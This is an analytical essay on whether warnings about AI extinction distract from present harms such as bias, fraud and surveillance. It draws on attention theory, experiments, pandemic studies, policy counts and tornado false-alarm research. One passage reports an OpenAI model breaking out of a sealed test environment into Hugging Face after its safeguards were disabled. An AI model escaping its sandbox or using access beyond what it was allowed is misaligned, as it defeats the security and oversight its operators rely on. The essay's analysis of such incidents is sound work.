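In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", such as the minutes in a news program or the compassion of its viewers. Dramatic and novel problems have an advantage. In this model, a problem's success is not strongly linked to the number of people it harms, as Shaimaa and Bialous (2023) explain in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*.

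The model fits the first link, from forecast to coverage, where the scarce resources are space, airtime and reporters who understand AI. An editor may find an insider's prediction of extinction much more newsworthy than the fiftieth wrongful arrest. But present harms can gain coverage even when space is limited. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a week, ten of them about AI, and all ten concern present harms. After an alarming forecast, it prints 30 stories about AI, of which 18 concern extinction and 12 concern present harms. Present harms get two more stories than before, because the added AI stories replace ones about other subjects, such as football or farming. Their share of AI coverage, however, falls from 100% to 40%, so a critic who measured share rather than number of stories would conclude that the forecast had distracted from them.

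The second link is between media coverage and public concern. *News media coverage of the U.S. social safety net* summarizes research finding that people tend to consider an issue more important when the media give it more attention. Coverage can also be out of proportion to harm. The same review reports that American news media pay more attention to breast cancer than to other cancers. Greater concern about one issue would distract people from others only if their capacity for worry were limited.

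The third link, from concern to the political agenda, depends on legislative time and ministers' attention. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, a study of two centuries of Swiss flood policy, draws on a theory that major policy changes require considerable public attention. A parliament that spends a session on superintelligence has less time to regulate face recognition, unless one bill covers both.

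At the last link, the scarce resources are money and staff. *Credible Threat*, a survey study of pandemics and climate change, found that people who saw either risk as a greater threat were more willing to have the government fund research to reduce it. Such support may not lead to spending, and any new spending may or may not take money from related causes. *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that aid for HIV/AIDS displaced aid for malaria in the mid-2000s, but found that COVID-19 did not consistently push HIV/AIDS, diabetes or Alzheimer's disease off the global health agenda in 2020. Staff can be harder to find than money. A regulator with 20 engineers who can audit AI systems may be unable to quickly hire 20 more, even if its budget doubles.

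Any effect of alarming forecasts could shrink between news coverage and funding. If warnings cut coverage of present harms by 20%, and each later step passed on half of the loss, public concern would fall by 10%, time on the political agenda by 5% and funding by 2.5%. But some people can skip steps. An executive can warn a minister in private, and a rich donor who reads a forecast can move money the same day. Opinion polls and counts of news stories would miss both kinds of influence.

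### Whether people have a limited capacity for worry

The psychologist Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, argues that people may have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one risk means less about others. Weber cautioned climate scientists who wanted to make global warming more frightening that doing so might reduce concern about other dangers.

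Weber's main evidence comes from an experiment with Argentine farmers. The farmers considered the same planting decisions in two scenarios and rated their worry about politics, weather and prices from 0 to 10. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. The farmers then worried more about the weather but less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about one of these risks tended to worry less about the other, with correlations of about −0.5.

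This result fits a finite pool of worry, but the farmers may have been reranking their risks sensibly. Their political worries included taxes, and a farmer who expects a poor harvest has less to lose from a tax on it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) calls this kind of reranking "rational prioritization" and distinguishes it from the exhaustion of a limited emotional resource. If AI forecasts exhaust people's capacity for worry, a false alarm can crowd out a real danger without anyone deciding that it should. But if people deliberately rank extinction above present harms, a critic needs to show that their judgment is wrong.

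Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people take one step against a danger and then stop, apparently because that step eases their worry. For example, radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray often stop searching and miss others. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, though storage may have reduced their need for insurance. A government might similarly set up an institute to study catastrophic AI risk, feel that it has dealt with AI, and do nothing about fraud and discrimination. This could happen even if voters were still just as concerned about those harms.

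Alarming forecasts could also increase attention to present harms. Worry about one risk can spread to others, which psychologists call affect generalization. Someone who reads that AI companies can't control their most advanced systems may become more suspicious of the software that screens job applicants. This spread seems more likely between two risks from the same companies than between unrelated risks such as terrorism and river pollution. But a reader who has just heard a forecast of human extinction might instead find a biased hiring decision trivial by comparison.

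Studies outside AI don't settle which effect is stronger. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025) cites evidence that worry about climate change fell during COVID-19 and during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that climate worry fell during the pandemic among 1,858 UK residents.

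### The critics' case

In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also objected that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes other people. This version of the argument could hold even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, because officials who consult only people who think about superintelligence may never hear from a tenant whom an algorithm has turned down for an apartment.

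The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list neglected harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Contractors who label data to make chatbots less offensive often do traumatic work for low pay. Hanna and Bender argue that AI companies misdirect regulators by publishing poor research about imaginary dangers. They cite executives who met President Biden in 2023 and made voluntary promises that, in their view, hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing real risks. Horgan explains in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* that their book, *The AI Con*, calls predictions of doom a form of hype because they imply that AI has extraordinary powers and that the public must trust its makers to control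 those powers.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The academics disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the topic drew attention away from AI's present uses and from critical voices. Because the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed, the distraction claim is not just a reaction to the publicity campaigns of 2023. The academics' agreement is weak evidence that the claim is true, since the study collected their impressions and did not measure what the public paid attention to.

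The argument returned in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the executives' call for a slowdown. Lennard found the timing of the warnings suspicious and argued that the same people probably benefit from both the AI boom and investment in AI safety. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that a decade of doom talk has, on net, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, since each new warning persuades venture capitalists to invest billions more. He considers this concentration of power a serious danger in itself.

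Marcus's claim about investors is testable, but he doesn't compare what they invested with what they would have invested without the warnings. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, while a sales pitch should make them rise. But a few days of stock prices are weak evidence, and private investors may react differently from the stock market.

Ball accepts that Coxon and many other alarmed insiders are sincere, but he borrows an argument from the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe that existential warnings may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also raises the question of blame, citing an OpenAI model that was supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment but broke into the data platform Hugging Face. Many reports said the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead explained that OpenAI had switched off the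 safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

Both accounts concern the same event, so a count of news stories would show no loss of attention to it. But the first may lead readers to ask how to stop machines from rebelling, while the second may lead them to ask why a company had such poor security. This is probably the critics' best argument, because it explains how a present failure can get plenty of coverage while the people responsible escape scrutiny. Ball says in his October essay that the real dispute is about this kind of framing, not probabilities. However, both accounts can be true. A model that looks for a way out of its test environment is a reason to worry about more capable models, even if better security would have stopped this one.

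Not all of these critics think AI is safe. Marcus agrees with Coxon that the leading companies are guilty of hubris. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation inadequate. Fox Business published those remarks less than a month after he had dismissed the extinction scare. Lennard, Ball and Marcus all used the scare to write about other harms, which is some evidence of spillover but does not show a net gain, because present harms might have received more coverage without the scare.

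### The distraction argument premise by premise

Few of these critics set out each step of their reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from the *Nature* editorial and similar articles. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that, if such talk has those effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

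| Claimed effect | Main objection to the claim | Why it might not distract |
|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment | Some of the money could go to reducing present harms |
| Executives dominate policy debates and promote self-regulation | Their influence comes from existing wealth and power, and many others also warn of extinction | The warnings strengthen the case for regulation |
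| Companies steer debate toward future risks | Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands | Frightened voters may demand more regulation now |
| Politicians focus on future AI | Recent laws and orders address deepfakes, bias and fraud | Politicians can deal with both |

Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, just after millions of people had seen from ChatGPT what the technology could do. That exposure is a good explanation for most of the increase, but warnings about AI could have added to it. A researcher could test this by comparing investment after prominent warnings with investment after new products.

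Swoboda and colleagues' second objection partly misses the complaint. They note that academics, politicians and civil society figures joined executives in signing a 2023 statement on extinction risk, but the signatures don't show who gets to meet the president. They also observe that tobacco and energy executives long dominated policy debates by minimizing risks. This shows that executives can be influential without warning of catastrophe, but it doesn't explain why AI executives now emphasize danger instead of denying it.

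As examples of corporate framing, Swoboda and colleagues cite Google's chief executive, who called biased results from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests the company wanted less discussion of danger. Both examples are from 2024, before the executives' warnings in September 2026 made it harder to deny that they steer debate toward future risks. However, their call for a slowdown supports Swoboda and colleagues' point that warnings can bring unwelcome regulation.

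The strongest of the four objections is based on legislation. In 2024 California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These actions refute the claim that politicians have attended only to hypothetical dangers, but they can't show whether politicians would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

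Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede that there may be some tradeoffs. For example, someone who worries about bias might want developers to clean offensive material out of training data, while someone who worries about extinction might consider that work useless.

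The reconstruction makes the critics' position easier to attack by presenting the four effects as a package. The critics would be right if just one of them occurred and drew attention from present harms. The reconstruction also leaves out that news editors have limited space and readers can worry about only so much, so alarming forecasts could distract from present harms even if none of the four effects occurred.

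One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development. The institute would benefit if people rejected the distraction argument, which is a good reason to check the paper's choice of examples, but not to dismiss its reasoning, since readers can test that for themselves.

Other defenders have similar ties. Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, and Matthew Connelly, its director at the time, replied to *Nature* in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. This answers the claim that any attention to extinction must come at the expense of present harms, but a regulator still has a limited number of engineers. They also argue that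 the two kinds of risk are connected. If algorithms that addict people to their phones worsen mental health, for instance, society will find every other threat harder to handle. Brauner and Chan similarly argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's present problems could help prevent extinction. Work that reduces both kinds of risk, such as requiring companies to secure their test environments, doesn't divert attention from present harms.

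### Nanotechnology as an earlier case

A similar dispute arose over nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. In the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If they multiplied out of control, they might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". By the early 2000s, companies were selling sunscreens that contained nanoparticles, and toxicologists were concerned about a more ordinary danger, because such particles can reach deep into the lungs and some long carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibers.

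When Prince Charles raised cautious concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, newspapers replaced them with a more dramatic one, running headlines that he feared a grey goo nightmare. He wrote the following year that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario.

The alarm may also have drawn attention to the more cautious concern about the toxicity of nanoparticles. In June 2003, soon after those headlines, the UK government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, dealt with grey goo in a short annex and found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It gave far more space to nanoparticles, and recommended that factories and laboratories treat them as hazardous and that the government spend £5–6 million a year for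 ten years on a center to study their toxicity and related questions.

Drexler came to regret the emphasis on grey goo. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that factories using nanotechnology would not need free-roaming machines that could copy themselves. A dangerous replicator would be very difficult to build, and someone would have to build it deliberately, with little reason to do so. They considered new weapons a more serious problem. They too thought attention was misplaced, but they wanted to shift it from one distant risk to another.

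The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the general argument in *If and Then* (2007), mainly about forecasts that technology would enhance human bodies and minds. He considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on implausible futures. He observed that writers begin by saying "if" a technology becomes possible, then discuss its consequences as though it were already on the way. In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache replied that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance while they could still change course. She argued that ethicists should work where they can do the most good, which is not always on the most current or most likely problem.

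Nordmann's warning about dropping the "if" is useful even if one rejects his conclusion. A 5% chance of a disaster should still be a 5% chance at the end of the argument. But Roache has the stronger argument about scarcity, because having limited time doesn't determine how ethicists should spend it.

There is little sign that fears of grey goo delayed research on toxicity. Toxicologists had been testing ultrafine particles on rats since about 1990. In 2004, close to the height of the grey goo publicity, two teams published studies of the damage that carbon nanotubes caused in rodents' lungs. US government spending on the health and environmental risks of nanotechnology then grew from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010. Spending might have grown faster without the distraction.

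In Britain, the research fell short of what experts wanted. The government declined to fund the proposed center, and in 2007 its own science advisers found that it had spent only about £3 million in five years on research into the toxicity and other health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Alarm about grey goo is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the Royal Society had already dismissed the scenario and the government was not diverting safety money to it. A better explanation is that ministers cared more about commercial success. In 2003 they had announced £90 million over six years to help industry develop very small-scale technology. Alarm about grey goo could still have done some harm by making every concern about nanotechnology sound like science fiction, but budgets and publication dates would not show this clearly.

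The grey goo case is only partly reassuring about AI. Philosophers who wrote about grey goo were not qualified to run inhalation studies on rats, so the two subjects hardly competed for staff. In AI, many machine-learning researchers could study either biased hiring software or the control of superintelligent systems, and some donors could fund either. Some of the people who now warn about AI also run the companies that governments are trying to regulate, whereas those who warned about grey goo had no products to sell.

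## What experiments and records show about diverted attention

Three survey experiments with 10,800 people are the most direct test so far of the distraction hypothesis. They test only how news affects public concern, which is one of the steps by which a forecast could affect budgets. Evidence on the other steps comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, counts of policy documents and grants, and research on tornado warnings.

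### Whether headlines about extinction reduce concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) divided people into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

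Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated AI's capability to cause each outcome. They were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, which mixes likelihood with capability. In Study 2, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons were therefore asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3, in June, 4,800 Americans answered all three questions, on capability, likelihood and impact.

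Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers adjusted their P values upward to account for the number of tests. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
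|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
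| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for those harms are positive, although only one is clearly different from zero after the adjustment.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the 5% significance threshold. That is a poor reason to dismiss it, since a p-value of 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049. The fall also fits a plausible form of distraction. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms no less likely but rated their impact as smaller, perhaps because almost anything looks minor next to human extinction.

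Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its P values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of the three ten-point ratings. The two studies' results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference in design may have mattered. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Study 2 also had each participant rate one statement of each kind, while Study 3 had each participant rate all the statements.

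In Study 3, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's capability, whichever headlines they had read. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they occurred.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, that reading about extinction promptly makes ordinary people less concerned about present harms. They can't show what months of such coverage would do. Rating scales also don't force people to choose between the two kinds of risk, because someone can give both the same high score. Participants in the first two studies did rank risks, and those in the first were invited to sign a petition for responsible AI, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

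The comparison with the control group also doesn't show what happens when headlines about existential risk replace other news, because the control group read no headlines. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about wrongful arrests. The participants were members of the public recruited online, while many critics are more worried about what ministers, editors and donors do.

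### Which warnings move people to act

Forecasts of extinction might also fail to distract people because people find them unpersuasive. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

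Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were the worst or second-worst in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to them and ranked them fourth of six.

The method only compares messages with each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people strongly. A low rank also doesn't mean that people reject the idea. In various polls, around 60% of respondents say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% in a five-country survey in June 2025 who were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. People may believe that a danger is real without seeing anything they could sign or demand in response.

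Three of the test's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and the fourth works at Blue State. Their stated aim is to mobilize the public. They take the danger of extinction seriously but recommend talking about jobs and children, because they expect this to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. They had a reason to hope the test would support this strategy, although its forced choices left them less room to influence the answers than a loosely worded poll would have.

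If campaigners follow this advice, worry about extinction will lead to more publicity for some present harms, but not necessarily all. Messages about inequality also did poorly, so a campaign built around the messages that worked best could neglect tenants and workers whom algorithms treat unfairly.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 warnings and the international summit that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm did more to interest people in regulation than any forecast had. The figures predate the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the pattern.

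### What COVID-19 displaced

The pandemic gave people across the world a large new worry within weeks, which made it a natural experiment on Weber's "finite pool of worry". *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, 2023) tested whether older worries shrank in the United States, Italy and China.

Sisco and colleagues distinguished worry from attention, which earlier work had often treated as the same thing. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers conclude that attention may be finite, but that there is limited evidence that worry is.

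*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier poster on the project, describes a dataset of about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, collected mostly between December 2019 and August 2020. About 15,000 of the responses came from surveys that followed people over time. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change as well.

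The news articles and tweets are the most relevant to the distraction hypothesis. When COVID-19 got more attention in either, climate change and terrorism got less, while the economy and unemployment got more. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so stories about it were often also about unemployment. Whether extinction forecasts displace coverage of present AI harms may likewise depend on whether journalists cover the two together. A reporter who covers a warning from an AI company may also mention the company's data centers and its chatbots' effect on teenagers, or may write only about superintelligence.

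British data show the same split between worry and attention. Evensen and colleagues found little change in climate concern between April 2019 and June 2020, and their respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19 even in the middle of the pandemic. Yet the number of tweets about climate change fell, according to The Psychologist's report on the team's analysis of about 124 million UK tweets. People who knew more of the news stories about climate change did not change their view of its severity any more than others did, which is a reason to doubt that a temporary loss of coverage quickly lowers concern.

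However, concern can persist without having much effect. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* warns that efforts to introduce lasting climate measures will suffer if repeated shocks distract society. If politicians respond to what people are talking about rather than what they would say in a survey, a fall in attention could delay a law even though nobody has become less worried.

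The pandemic is an imperfect guide to how AI forecasts affect attention. COVID-19 was killing people and closing schools, which gave people much stronger reason to pay attention than a prediction does, so it probably shows the upper end of how much a new risk can displace other concerns. But climate change was a long-established concern by 2020, and newer or less familiar worries, such as the use of algorithms to screen tenants, might be easier to displace. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* also suggests that pressing daily concerns may reduce climate anxiety most among people already facing hardship, which population averages could hide.

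### Which harms appear in AI policy

If extinction forecasts had taken over the political agenda, AI legislation should rarely mention present harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed and enacted laws, executive orders and agency rules. It counted how many mentioned each of 24 risks and how many of those described specific measures against it. The table shows nine of the risks, and a document can appear in several rows.

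| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI that pursues its own goals against human interests | 38 | 10 |
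| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The scenario at the center of most extinction forecasts, an AI that pursues its own goals, appears in fewer than 6% of the documents, while privacy appears in 27% and fraud in 23%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that federal policymakers have focused mainly on runaway AI.

Critics can still find support in the same figures. More documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination. AI's environmental harm and its effects on workers, two of the main harms that critics consider neglected, are among the least mentioned, and only two documents contain detailed measures on the environment. Several rows also don't belong clearly to either side of the debate. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, include both hacking, which is already causing trouble, and an AI system's ability to copy itself.

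Low coverage of a risk doesn't show that talk of extinction drew attention away from it, though. Hung and colleagues suggest that environmental and economic harms get little coverage because they raise questions of fairness on which the many affected groups struggle to agree. If so, these harms would have received little coverage even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Some newer technical risks are just as neglected. Only nine documents mention the dangers of many AI systems interacting with each other.

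The counts have other limits. Hung and colleagues gave a minor bill and a major executive order equal weight, and relied on a language model to classify the documents. They also left out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. A ban on hiring discrimination, for example, also covers biased software, so the table probably understates people's protection against present harms.

Most importantly, the table combines six years in one total, so it cannot show whether there would have been more or fewer than 87 documents on discrimination without the prominent warnings of 2023. The distraction hypothesis predicts that present harms received less attention after those warnings. The documents have dates, so a researcher could compare the periods before and after, ideally alongside a country where the warnings got little publicity.

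*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) finds that the safety concerns African governments raise about AI are overwhelmingly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Kenya's strategy, for example, discusses job losses and the power of technology platforms. Extinction forecasts have evidently not diverted attention from present harms there, but this may be because African officials paid little attention to the forecasts.

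### The visibility gap

The best-documented argument that attention has been misdirected is about international meetings more than national laws. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers study and the risks that prominent governance initiatives discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Bias appeared in 71 of the papers, misinformation in 45, privacy in 28, and extreme or catastrophic risks in two.

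They contrast this with the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a set of talks on AI among seven wealthy democracies. In their view, technical safety and speculative catastrophes dominated both. The summit's program partly supports this view, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects connected to existential risk and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

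This kind of gap could exist without any distraction. The summit's organizers said they were leaving bias and misinformation to existing international processes and national governments. If those processes carried on as before, the summit added a forum for catastrophic risks without taking attention from present harms. But if ministers and their staff neglected those processes to prepare for the summit, present harms did lose attention. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues don't test which happened. They counted papers but not the topics on governments' agendas, so they quantified only one side of the gap.

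The count of two papers on catastrophe may also be too low. The review began with papers its authors suggested and added more from a database search. That search excluded books, opinion pieces and reports published outside academic channels, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. It also ended in July 2023, only two months after the best-known statement on extinction.

Even a perfect count of papers would not show how governments should divide their time, because the number of papers on a risk depends partly on how easy it is to study. Researchers can study bias in a chatbot with a few hundred test questions, but they cannot run an experiment on human extinction. A meeting that divided its time among risks in proportion to the number of papers on each would neglect any danger that is severe but hard to measure.

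### Searches and grants after the 2023 warnings

After extinction forecasts became prominent in the spring of 2023, Google searches rose for 11 of 14 topics, campaigners and organizations associated with AI's present harms, including algorithmic bias and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Much of this rise probably reflects growing interest in AI as a whole. After a statistical adjustment for that interest, most of the relationships between these searches and searches about existential risk were too weak to distinguish from zero. Copyright was an exception. Searches about it tended to be lower when searches about existential risk were higher, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to be higher at those times.

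Funding for groups that work on present harms also did not decline. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalized groups, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies together promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

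These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but not a smaller or slower loss. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so staff may have planned the August awards before the warnings. The foundations might also have given more if none of their potential partners had become interested in extinction risk. Some may have given more because the forecasts made them fear that present harms would be overlooked, and the extra money would have helped to prevent that.

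No one appears to have published a count of research funding or news coverage by type of AI harm for 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because AI companies' warnings became most prominent in those years.

### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

If experts predict a catastrophe that doesn't come, people may also stop listening to them about present risks such as fraud or discrimination. Researchers call the loss of response after false alarms the "cry wolf effect" and have studied it most closely for tornadoes. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

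*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. With other factors equal, tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

The study is valuable because it measures deaths instead of what people say they would do. But casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it, so the study can only infer that people did. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have taken protective action, but a county's rate did not predict how common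 its residents thought false alarms were. If residents don't notice the difference between counties, it is unclear how it could make them complacent, and some other feature of those counties may explain part of the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States that the actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. This result may be less general than it seems, because false-alarm rates were so high almost everywhere that an effect of lower rates would be hard to detect. The average rate in the participants' counties was about 87%, and roughly 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm.

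Lim and colleagues also describe a study by Ripberger and others in which false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future tornadoes. Missed tornadoes reduced trust too, so a forecaster can't protect their credibility simply by issuing fewer warnings. Simmons and Sutter reached a similar conclusion about casualties, because earlier warnings reduced them about as much as false alarms increased them.

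If each warning means a 25% chance of a tornado, three out of four warnings should be followed by no tornado, even when the weather service is perfectly calibrated. The public may see those warnings as errors unless the service states the probability.

Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AI warnings, however. A tornado warning expires within hours, and residents can see whether a tornado came. Many AI warnings have no date, so they never clearly become false alarms, and people may lose trust gradually or not at all. The tornado studies also examine whether false alarms weaken the response to the same danger. They don't show whether a failed forecast of extinction would make people ignore a warning about AI fraud, which is the effect that matters for the distraction hypothesis.

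### What each kind of evidence measures

Most of these studies measure something close to distraction, but none follows a single forecast from the news to a budget.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Headline experiments (Hoes and Gilardi) | Ratings of AI risks after people read five headlines | Lasting effects, or competition for news space, budgets or laws |
| Message test (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Which messages people find most and least compelling | Whether one message reduces concern about another risk |
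| Pandemic studies (Sisco and colleagues, Evensen and colleagues) | Changes in worry and attention when a new threat arrived | Whether a forecast would have the same effect as a threat people were living through |
| Policy documents (Hung and colleagues) | How many US federal documents mention each AI risk | Change over time, the importance of each document, or protection from general laws |
| Review of papers (Domínguez Hernández and colleagues) | How many academic papers discuss each AI risk | How governments divide their time, or how large each risk is |
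| Searches and grants in 2023 | Public curiosity and the decisions of a few donors | What would have happened without the warnings |
| Tornado studies (Simmons and Sutter, Trainor and colleagues, Lim and colleagues) | Casualties and protective action where false alarms are common | Whether a failed warning about one danger weakens the response to another |

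## How to set priorities between uncertain distant risks and measured present ones

Even if researchers prove that extinction forecasts take attention away from fraud or discrimination, people will still disagree about whether that is a mistake. The probability of a disaster isn't enough to settle the question. Homeowners insure against fires that will probably never happen, and a government may sensibly spend nothing on a likely disaster if spending wouldn't help.

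### When a small probability justifies action

One simple rule compares what a precaution should save, on average, with what it costs. The precaution is worth taking when

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, r is the share of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost. The lowest probability that justifies acting is therefore C/(r × L).

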